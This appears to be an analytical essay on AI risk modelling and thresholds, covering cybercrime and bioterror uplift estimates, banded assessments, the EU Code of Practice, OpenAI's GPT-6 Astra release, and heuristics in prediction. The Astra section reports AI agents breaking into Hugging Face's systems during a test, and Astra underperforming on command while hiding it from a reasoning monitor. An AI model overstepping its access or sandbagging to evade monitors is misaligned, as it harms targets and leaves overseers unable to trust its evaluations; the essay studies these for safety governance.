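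The finding of uplift in seven of nine scenarios is weak evidence about actual cybercrime, because eight of the nine models rely on one language model's answers. Asking an AI system how dangerous AI systems are is also somewhat circular. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) worry in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that more capable systems might recognise such an exercise and bias their answers.

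Other assumptions bias the estimates in opposite directions. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't improve, which probably overstates the harm. They also handle rare, enormous losses badly, because the experts gave ranges for the average damage and not for the worst cases, which probably understates the harm. The nine scenarios also leave out much of cybercrime. Jackson and colleagues report a concern raised at the workshop that many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds, which can help a defender set priorities but can't show that a system is safe.

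Although the method is intended to inform deployment, SaferAI's team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers at this stage. The team recommends using them only for relative comparisons and for judging the direction of change. A developer could therefore use these models to decide which safeguard to build first, but not yet to show that the remaining harm is below a preset limit.

### Coarser numbers

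If the inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten, a modeller could stop pretending to know more than that. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use broad bands in place of precise probabilities. As Murray and colleagues describe the method, an assessor places a scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity, each spanning orders of magnitude, and reads off one of ten risk levels. The likelihood comes from three terms:

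$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

This is much quicker than estimating every step of an attack at five levels of AI ability, so assessors can consider a wider range of risks. Wisakanto and colleagues have them do so systematically, using a taxonomy of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths forward from the system to possible harms, and backward from harms to whatever in the system might enable them. A list of familiar attacks could miss some of these paths. Murray and colleagues warn that this approach may produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

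However, bands lose information. Suppose each band covers a tenfold range, such as $10m to $100m a year. The ransomware example's 4.8-fold increase, from $15m to $72m, wouldn't change its band, but an increase from $95m to $105m would. Bands are useful for a first pass over many risks, to separate the trivial from the catastrophic, but less so for deciding whether a new model is noticeably riskier than the last one or whether a safeguard has worked.

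### Biological attacks and computer worms

Cybercrime modellers can consult decades of incident reports. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that there is no comparable record for biological attacks, and that experts have to reason about events that have never occurred.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, nevertheless produced numbers for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group makes a virus and starts an epidemic. His model has six parameters:

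- how many people there are with a given level of scientific training
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share the authorities would catch or stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then supposes that AI improves enough to raise the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and to help attackers draw up workable plans. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected annual deaths from 2,000 to 14,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record at forecasting) reviewed the model and supplied their own figures. In their median estimates, the chance rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

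The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts a broader question without using a model of this kind. In its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of any human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities.

The three increases are about sevenfold, sixfold and fivefold. Their similarity adds only limited support, because the reviewers had Righetti's analysis, the same institute helped him run a forecasting survey, and the questions covered different events. Each figure is also very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI abilities and 0.15% to 13% with them, so the ranges overlap.

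The institute's study also found that experts can badly misjudge AI's abilities. Most expected the abilities in question to arrive between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. This mistake doesn't by itself refute their estimate of what would follow from such abilities. If a risk model estimates an AI's abilities separately from their consequences, a developer can correct the first estimate with a new test and keep the second. But experts who misjudged the abilities so badly may not deserve much confidence about the consequences.

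In GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, like WannaCry and NotPetya. The main bottleneck they identify is finding flaws in widely used software that let a worm spread without anyone clicking on anything and take over each machine. They conclude that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers find and exploit such flaws, the additional damage could plausibly reach billions of dollars a year.

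Expressing harms in the same units makes it possible to compare different kinds. Righetti values his 12,000 additional expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, well above the billions of dollars in harm from worms. This gives a developer with limited time some reason to work on biological safeguards first, even though the two scenarios assume different advances in AI. However, the 90% range for expected deaths in the AI scenario runs from 1,200 to 305,000, and anyone who cites the $100 billion figure should include that range.

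People can agree about the size of a risk and still disagree about what to do about it. GovAI also surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. Their median estimate of the probability of an attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed the worm-building ability was widely available. But they disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would reduce the risk most.

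### Asking for the total instead

A developer could use a similar survey as a shortcut, describing a new AI model to experts in detail and asking them directly how much harm it will cause in a year. Critics of the step-by-step approach think the direct answer would often be more accurate, because an expert can account for anything that seems important, including factors the modeller left out of the formula.

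Their best example is feedback. In the ransomware case, AI doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, which makes ransomware more profitable. If that attracted twice as many gangs as the model assumed, 120 instead of 60, the annual harm would rise from $72m to $144m. But firms losing that much money would spend more on security. If they halved the gangs' chance of success at two of the four steps, the harm would then fall to $36m. The $72m estimate includes neither reaction, and it isn't clear which would be stronger. Governments might also intervene, and defenders might use the same AI to find and repair flaws in their own software. Murray and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, which is that their method does not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although a higher chance should attract more of them.

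A related weakness concerns uncertainty that the factors share. An AI system that turns out to be good at writing malware will probably be good at hiding it as well. Take two equally likely possibilities for the gangs. In one, AI helps a great deal, and they make 3,600 attempts with a 9% chance of success. In the other it helps little, and they make 1,200 attempts with a 3% chance. On average there are 2,400 attempts and a 6% chance, as before, and multiplying those averages gives $72m. The true expected harm is

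$$\frac{3{,}600 \times 0.09 + 1{,}200 \times 0.03}{2} \times \$0.5\text{m} = \$90\text{m}$$

because the high values occur together.

SaferAI's simulation captures some of the links between risk factors. It ties the factors to AI test scores and draws all the values in each run from the same expert, so a pessimistic expert's estimates stay together. Modelling the remaining links would require many more estimates. Five factors have 10 possible pairs and ten factors have 45, as Jackson and colleagues note, and bad guesses about the links could distort the results more than leaving them out.

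Defenders of the step-by-step method reply that people reason better about narrow questions. Someone who knows how criminals break into small firms may not know how many such criminals there are. Some older research on elicitation supports splitting questions up, though it may not carry over to AI-assisted attacks. Experts who are asked one broad question may also imagine different attacks, and then nobody can tell whether their answers differ because they disagree or because they had different attacks in mind. A single total also doesn't show which step a safeguard should target.

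The critics have a good answer to part of this. If experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the pieces fit together, and the modeller has settled that for them by choosing the formula. Their agreement on the narrow questions then hides the largest uncertainty. Even the experts' different mental pictures could be an advantage, since averaging over many imagined attacks covers more possibilities than one detailed scenario. Murray and colleagues themselves accept that splitting a step too finely can leave out routes an expert would have allowed for without thinking about it.

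The critics seem to have the stronger case on accuracy alone where feedback is large, as it is in crime. But a direct estimate lacks most of what makes a model useful to anyone other than its author. A regulator who distrusts a company's modelled total of $72m can ask how it arrived at the figure of 60 gangs, but would have much less to ask about if the company's experts had estimated the $72m directly.

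The modeller can also use each method to check the other. If the experts' direct estimate were $200m, the modeller would have to look for what the formula had left out or what the experts had exaggerated. Jackson and colleagues similarly recommend using several models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. Agreement between the models gives some reassurance, unless they share a mistake, and comparing them where they disagree shows which assumptions matter.

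*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative that would include defenders in the calculation. The whole model would be a Bayesian network, a diagram of which quantities influence which, with a probability for each combination. SaferAI uses such networks to combine its estimates, but this version includes defensive measures as separate quantities in the diagram. However, a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other. The number of estimates also grows quickly, since a quantity that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations.

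Nobody has yet shown which approach gives better totals for AI-enabled attacks, and there may never be enough catastrophes to find out for those. Ordinary cybercrime offers a better chance. Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before uplift studies and comparing them with the results. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both steal and encrypt a victim's files. Security companies could check this. If this increase didn't appear, the model would need revising. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI systems and criminals' habits are changing at the same time.

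## The case for thresholds that combine the two

Developers can't wait years for that evidence, because they release new models every few months. Supporters of thresholds accept that risk models are rough but still want to use them earlier in the process. Analysts would make their estimates before anyone is waiting for a launch and use those estimates to choose a rule. When the launch came, the developer would apply the rule without reopening the estimates.

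### Turning a limit on harm into a test score

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung set out this approach in their 2024 paper *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. They think risk thresholds are better founded than capability thresholds because they deal directly with harm. For instance, a risk threshold might be that an AI system must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. Nobody can yet reliably check whether a system meets such a limit. A capability threshold is easier to test, but someone has to justify where it is set.

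They therefore recommend that companies first choose risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

The earlier ransomware example, in which AI added $57m a year to the expected harm, shows how this could work. Suppose a risk model gives that figure for an AI system that can solve 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and smaller figures for weaker systems. Suppose also that a regulator will accept at most $10m of extra harm a year. If $D$ is the extra harm without safeguards and $L$ is the limit, then whenever $D$ exceeds $L$ the safeguards must prevent at least this share of the extra harm:

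$$s = 1 - \frac{L}{D}$$

| Tasks solved | Extra harm per year | Share safeguards must prevent | Share if the true harm is three times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2m | none | none |
| 40% | $8m | none | 58% |
| 60% | $25m | 60% | 87% |
| 80% | $57m | 82% | 94% |

The capability threshold should be between 40% and 60% of tasks. An engineer who knows nothing about ransomware gangs can run the test and tell from the result what the system needs.

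The last column shows how sensitive the threshold is to the estimates. An error of a factor of three would move it to somewhere between 20% and 40%, and an error that large is easy to make when some inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten. A cautious regulator could use the stricter column, but might then require some unnecessary safeguards. Either threshold would still rest on uncertain estimates, which the number alone doesn't show. Once "40% of tasks" is written into a policy, people may forget that it depended on a guess about the number of gangs, and leave it in place after the guess has gone out of date.

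Koessler and her co-authors also want regulators to work on risk thresholds, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk the public should bear. The researchers would give risk thresholds a more direct role in decisions if risk estimates become more reliable.

### If-then commitments

A threshold affects decisions only if someone has promised to act on it. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment, described such promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The developer commits in advance that if a model has a certain capability, it will delay deployment, or even development, until certain protections are in place. In one of his examples, the capability is being able to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is ensuring that consumers have no easy way to get that help from the model.

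Part of the appeal is political. Someone who expects a model to reach the threshold next year and someone who thinks that is decades away can support the same commitment, since the sceptic doesn't expect it to be a burden any time soon. A general pause in AI development would be a burden immediately, whoever turned out to be right.

The approach works only if the developer notices the capability and has the protections ready before somebody misuses it. A company that discovers in launch week that its model has crossed a threshold must choose between an expensive delay and rushed safeguards.

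### What other industries do

Industries with a longer history of dangerous technology also combine fixed requirements with estimates. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found both in all five.

The fixed part is called deterministic analysis. Engineers pick a small number of severe but credible accidents and show that the design would survive them. They make pessimistic assumptions and don't consider how likely each accident is, and the result is a pass or a fail. A nuclear operator, for example, has to show that emergency cooling would prevent core damage after a sudden breach in the cooling system, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time. A probabilistic analysis can cover thousands of accident sequences, with realistic assumptions, and produces a profile of their likelihood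 and severity. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 did much to convince the nuclear industry that it needed probabilistic analysis as well, because it was caused by a cascade of equipment failures and human errors that engineers had struggled to predict with the older method.

The balance differs between industries. Aircraft makers must demonstrate that a plane can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Banks rely mostly on probabilities, but supervisors also make them show they could survive a specified severe recession. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines will stay watertight, is the strictest. It accepts only evidence that someone can verify by observation, measurement or test, which excludes probability estimates. But submarine engineers have used probabilities to assess fires in new lithium-ion batteries,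 for which they had no such evidence.

This comparison is good evidence that mixing the two methods is normal. It is weaker evidence that the mixture made these industries safe, since a survey of practices can't separate its effect from the effects of everything else they did. The pass-or-fail part also contains an estimate, because somebody had to decide which accidents were "credible".

Touzet and colleagues conclude that AI needs both parts, and that for some catastrophes developers should have to prove that their systems are safe. They also explain why developers can't do this with current models. Engineers design a reactor from known physical laws, whereas developers train a model on data and understand little of how it works internally. Nobody can list every credible accident for a system with so many uses. A model may find a way around a boundary that looked firm, and nobody can test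 a real loss of control directly. They therefore want much more research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.

Capability thresholds give less assurance than a reactor's cooling test. A reactor that passes the test should survive the accident the test covers, but a model that stays below a capability threshold has only failed to show a dangerous ability so far, and crossing the threshold means more work for its developer. Limits on what a system can access are more like the cooling test, because engineers can inspect the barrier between an agent and the internet without understanding the model behind it. However, a model that is good at hacking may break through.

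### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU adopted a similar mixture in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The Code's chapter on safety and security applies to developers of the most capable models. For each systemic risk they identify, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, signatories agree to build scenarios using state-of-the-art risk modelling and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They then compare the result with risk tiers they defined beforehand. They must define these tiers by what a model can do, may add risk estimates, and must allow a safety margin. Signatories also agree that if they find a risk unacceptable, they will not go ahead until they have reduced it.

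This resembles what Koessler and her co-authors proposed but is much looser. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number, and each company chooses its own tiers. Two signatories could therefore accept very different amounts of risk and both comply.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risks are mandatory. Signing gives a developer a recognised way to show that it meets those duties, at least until the EU has formal technical standards. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, has to show compliance by other means. Since August 2026, a developer that neglects these duties has risked a fine under the Act, whether or not it signed.

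### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good test of the threshold approach, because the company had written the rule almost 16 months before needing it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two capability thresholds. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches Critical.

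A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, equipped with tools, it can find and develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human involved. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and a hardened system is one with extra defences. A model also qualifies if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a broad goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

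OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. It also restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

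OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slowdown to both the threshold finding of 7 August and a break-in a few weeks earlier. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. OpenAI had also already decided to monitor all training and testing in which its strongest models used tools, and as a direct result of the 7 August finding, it extended this monitoring to everything Astra did with tools. If a monitor raises a top-priority alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI, monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it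 monitors.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and announced on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and attacked through a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 newer flaws, on which Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

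OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes longer trials in which experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra needed 29 hours to break into a widely used browser. The experts then noticed that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual defences, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from limited access.

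OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The model is trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate monitors block dangerous answers that get through. Another system checks its reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. Vetted security professionals can apply for fuller access, called Daybreak Blue. On a test of writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue.

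### What the rule settled

In the rule, OpenAI had already decided that hacking ability mattered, described a dangerous level of it and attached a consequence to that level, all before it had such a model to sell. These things would have been hard to agree on in August. Inconclusive early results were then enough to trigger expensive precautions.

Deciding whether Astra had crossed the threshold still required judgement. The wording doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", and the successful trials that OpenAI described in detail involved one browser and one operating system. Irregular, an outside security company, gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have emphasized that last result,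 but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

"Halt further development" also turned out to be less drastic than it sounds, because the halt lasts only until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had said in the Framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it still described a revision as future work, and some training of Astra was continuing under the stricter controls.

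The release itself depended on the broadest judgement of all, which was whether the safeguards would "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal report, and OpenAI's leadership took the decision. In its public summary of that report, OpenAI names three catastrophes that it wants to prevent:

- an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system
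- the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure
- an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars

For each one, OpenAI assessed whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs. But the summary gives no probability for any of them and no figure for expected harm. OpenAI publicly answered two of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, what could go wrong and roughly how bad it would be, but not how likely it is. The internal report must include an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, though the Framework doesn't require a number.

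### Are the safeguards sufficient?

Risk modellers object that this leaves out the step from hazard to risk. The Framework also doesn't define how much risk is too much. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that "sufficiently" minimising the risk could be the standard for any dangerous capability. That criticism was about the High level, but OpenAI used the same phrase when it released a Critical model.

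With its other safeguards switched off, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of hacking requests designed to get past a model's training, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, almost fivefold, though the comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage because the requests were designed to defeat earlier models. But Astra is also much better at hacking. If each successful request did five times as much damage with Astra, that would cancel out the improvement in refusals.

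The number of attempted attacks matters just as much. Suppose the safeguards together stop 99% of serious attacks. On average, one attack would succeed per decade if there were 10 attempts a year, but 100 would succeed every year if there were 10,000. Anyone who calls these safeguards sufficient is assuming something about the number of attempts, even if they don't say so.

Defenders of thresholds can reply that nobody has a reliable number to use instead. SaferAI's own team advises against basing decisions on the exact outputs of its models, and a bad estimate could make a release look safer than it is. A threshold only marks the point at which the developer should start taking precautions. OpenAI could act on 7 August because it only had to establish that it couldn't rule something out. If it had needed a risk estimate first, it might have spent August recruiting experts while Astra's training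 continued.

I find this reply convincing for the decision to start precautions, but much less so for the decision to release.

Releasing a model needs stronger evidence than pausing work on it, because releasing too early can do irreversible damage, whereas taking precautions too early wastes some time and money.

Even as a trigger, a threshold works only if the model shows its full ability in tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK AI Security Institute also found Astra much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch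 covert underperformance reliably. Risk models have the same weakness, since their calculations would use falsely low scores if a model hid its abilities.

### Safety cases

For the release decision, supporters of thresholds can ask for a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The main claim might be that criminals can't use a model to shut down a power grid. The developer divides this into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For example, it might claim that the model refuses requests for help with such an attack, and that monitors catch the requests it fails to refuse. Reviewers can then look for the weakest claim.

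OpenAI moved in this direction after releasing Astra. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. According to a Chinese news report by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team must write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and each senior reviewer can veto the run.

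The dissenting report addresses a known weakness, which is that people trying to prove a system safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned of this and would rather people tried to show that the system is unsafe.

Another weakness is arithmetical. Suppose a safety case depends on ten claims, all of which must be true, and reviewers are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, their confidence in the whole case should be only

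$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Being 99.9% confident in the whole case requires being about 99.99% confident in every claim. Backup safeguards help because only one of them has to work. Three safeguards that each fail 5% of the time would all fail about once in 8,000 attempts, again assuming they fail independently. But a single jailbreak might defeat all three. OpenAI tries to reduce this risk in biology by training the model's refusals separately from the classifiers that check its answers.

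Once reviewers put figures on their confidence, they are estimating probabilities again, and they need to know what probability would be good enough. Koessler and her co-authors wanted companies to set that probability first. OpenAI's Framework defines how large a harm must be to count as severe, but sets no limit on how likely that harm may be. A published limit of, say, one chance in 10,000 a year would define "sufficiently", even if reviewers then disagreed about whether Astra met it.

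## When ignoring information improves prediction

A published limit of one chance in 10,000 would help only if reviewers could estimate the probability well enough to compare it with the limit. Psychologists who study heuristics have found that trying to improve a prediction by considering more of the relevant facts can make it worse, even when the extra facts are accurate and cost nothing to collect.

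Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a shorter rule is more accurate in some situations, though it does badly in others. People usually explain rules of thumb as giving up some accuracy to save effort, but there is no such trade-off when the shorter rule is also more accurate. Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues call the study of which rules suit which environments "ecological rationality". An environment here means the statistical properties of a problem, such as how many past cases there are to learn from, how noisy they are, and how much the available clues overlap.

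### Three short rules

Take-the-best is a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two cities has more people. It uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts that serve as clues, ranked by their validity. A cue's validity is how often it gives the right answer when it distinguishes between the two things:

$$v_i = \frac{\text{correct inferences using cue } i}{\text{possible inferences using cue } i}$$

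The user checks the most valid cue first. If only one city has the feature, the user picks that city and stops. Otherwise the user moves on to the next cue.

Suppose having a football team in the top league has a validity of 0.9, having a university 0.8 and having an exhibition centre 0.7. City A has only the football team, and City B has only the other two. Someone using take-the-best picks A without looking at the universities. Someone using a second rule, tallying, counts the cues in favour of each city, treats them as equally important, and picks B. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives each cue the weight that makes the predictions fit past cases as closely as possible, then adds up the weighted cues.

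A third rule, the fast-and-frugal tree, sorts cases into categories by asking one question at a time. Every question offers at least one exit, so the user often stops early. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, describe one that helps doctors decide whether a patient with a suspected heart attack needs intensive care:

1. Is a part of the heart trace called the ST segment raised? If so, the patient is at high risk and goes to intensive care.
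2. If not, is chest pain the main symptom? If it isn't, the patient is at low risk and gets an ordinary bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any other symptom on a short list? If so, the risk is high. If not, it is low.

In a decision tree for suspected heart attacks, a patient with a raised ST segment on the heart trace goes to intensive care after one question, whatever the other signs. A patient with a normal trace goes there after three questions if they have chest pain and one listed symptom. The designer can change the balance of errors by moving the points at which the doctor stops and decides. For example, sending every patient without chest pain to an ordinary bed before checking the heart trace would cause fewer false alarms but more missed heart attacks. According to Aikman and colleagues, the original tree can sort patients more accurately than logistic regression, a statistical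 method that weights all the information to calculate a probability.

### Fitting the past and predicting the future

Gigerenzer, Jean Czerlinski and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best, tallying and multiple regression on 20 real data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook. One task was to say which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Regression fitted the first half best but predicted the second half worst. Take-the-best was the most accurate on average, although it used only 2.4 cues per decision and the other two used 7.7. The team also asked experienced decision theorists to guess the result, and they expected take-the-best to do five to ten percentage points worse than regression.

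The explanation lies in how prediction errors arise. Let $h(x)$ be the true pattern and $y$ the actual outcome, which differs from $h(x)$ by random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\hat{f}_D(x)$ be the prediction that a method makes after learning from a sample $D$. Averaged over all the samples the method might have received, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat{f}_D(x))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat{f}_D(x)]-h(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{f}_D(x)-\mathbb{E}[\hat{f}_D(x)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}$$

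Bias is how far the method's average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions would change if it learned from a different sample. No method can remove the noise, so the choice of method affects only bias and variance. A crude method often has more bias, but it may have so much less variance that its total error is smaller.

For example, suppose a firm has two offices. The first receives an average of 10 phishing emails a day and the second 12, with a standard deviation of 6 in each, but the firm doesn't know these figures. It has records for $n$ days and wants to predict tomorrow's number for each office. It could use each office's own average, which has no bias and a variance of $36/n$. Or it could ignore the difference between the offices and use one shared average for both. The expected value of that average is 11, which is off by 1 for each office, so the squared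 bias is 1. But it uses twice as many observations, so its variance is only $18/n$.

| Days of records | Error using separate averages | Error using one shared average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0 | 5.5 |
| 18 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

These figures leave out the noise, which adds 36 to both. The firm predicts better by treating the offices as identical when it has fewer than 18 days of records, even though the offices differ, and by treating them separately when it has more.

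Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted curves of increasing complexity to samples of 30 observations from London's daily temperatures in 2000. The more complex curves always fitted the 30 points better, but a fairly simple curve (a polynomial of degree four) made the best predictions. In a test on artificial data with a known true pattern, a curve too simple to match the pattern predicted better than a much more flexible one that could match it exactly.

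Take-the-best also succeeds because its variance is low. The flexible methods could in principle give every answer that take-the-best gives, so it has no advantage in bias. But its user never estimates how the cues depend on one another, and such estimates vary a lot between small samples. When Gigerenzer and Brighton ranked the cues in a way that allowed for these dependencies, accuracy on the city task fell to about the level of the more complex methods. Ignoring dependencies can still make predictions worse. In one artificial environment, where the cues were unrelated to one another, the version that allowed for dependencies predicted better.

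### Equal shares against optimised portfolios

Investors face a version of this problem when they divide money among $N$ assets. The economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to do this optimally, given each asset's average return and how the returns vary together. In practice, investors have to estimate these quantities from past prices, which for 25 assets means estimating 350 numbers (25 averages, 25 variances and 300 covariances). The simplest alternative is to put $1/N$ of the money into each asset, which requires no estimates.

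DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared equal division with 14 optimising models on seven sets of data. As Gigerenzer and Brighton describe the test, each model learned from ten years of data and chose a portfolio for the next month. The researchers then moved the ten-year window forward by a month and repeated the exercise until the data ran out. None of the models was consistently better than equal division on any of three measures:

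- the Sharpe ratio, which is the return above that of a safe asset, relative to how much the return fluctuates
- the certainty-equivalent return, which is the guaranteed return an investor would accept in exchange for the risky one
- turnover, which is how much trading the strategy requires

Dividing money equally among assets ranked first out of 15 strategies on certainty-equivalent return, second on turnover and fifth on the Sharpe ratio. DeMiguel and colleagues concluded that errors in the estimates cancelled out the gains from optimising. They calculated that, for a portfolio of 25 assets, an optimising model would need more than 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform equal division.

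This is strong evidence against one way of using the data, but it doesn't show that investors should ignore the data altogether. *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the comparison and found that equal division is still hard to beat. But estimates of average returns are the least reliable information and do more damage than estimates of how returns vary together, so many researchers have turned to strategies that use only the latter. Equal division also doesn't cover the choice of assets, which somebody has to make before dividing the money.

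### Simple and complex signs of bank failure

In 2012 Andrew Haldane, then head of financial stability at the Bank of England, and the economist Vasileios Madouros applied these ideas to banking regulation in a speech, *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). A dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze to the frisbee stays roughly constant, without calculating wind speed and rotation. Regulators, by contrast, had made their rules more complex. The first Basel agreement on bank capital, in 1988, was 30 pages long, and the third, in 2010, was 616. Over roughly the same period, the number of calculations a large bank needed to work out its capital requirement rose from single figures to several million.

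Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses, mainly shareholders' money. The simplest measure is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total assets. The more complex risk-based ratio gives safer assets less weight. Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the financial crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Those 37 had entered the crisis with leverage ratios that were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the other banks', a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-based ratios did not differ significantly.

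The result reversed when the two economists looked at about 8,500 US banks, most of them small. Here the risk-based ratio was a significant predictor of failure and the leverage ratio was not. One possible reason is that US regulators already enforced a minimum leverage ratio, so banks that wanted to take more risk bought riskier assets. Another is that risks are easier to measure in a small regional bank than in a global one.

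Haldane and Madouros also used the US banks to test how sample size affects prediction. They fitted models to random samples of different sizes and tested them on 4,279 other banks, repeating this 10,000 times. The complex model combined five kinds of indicator, including capital, earnings and holdings of easily sold assets. With a sample of 100 banks, it predicted worse than each indicator on its own, and even worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. Only about 5% of the banks failed, so a typical sample of 100 gave the model only about five failures to learn from. With 1,000 banks, the complex model predicted better than the assumption of equal risk, but still worse than a single indicator of easily sold assets.

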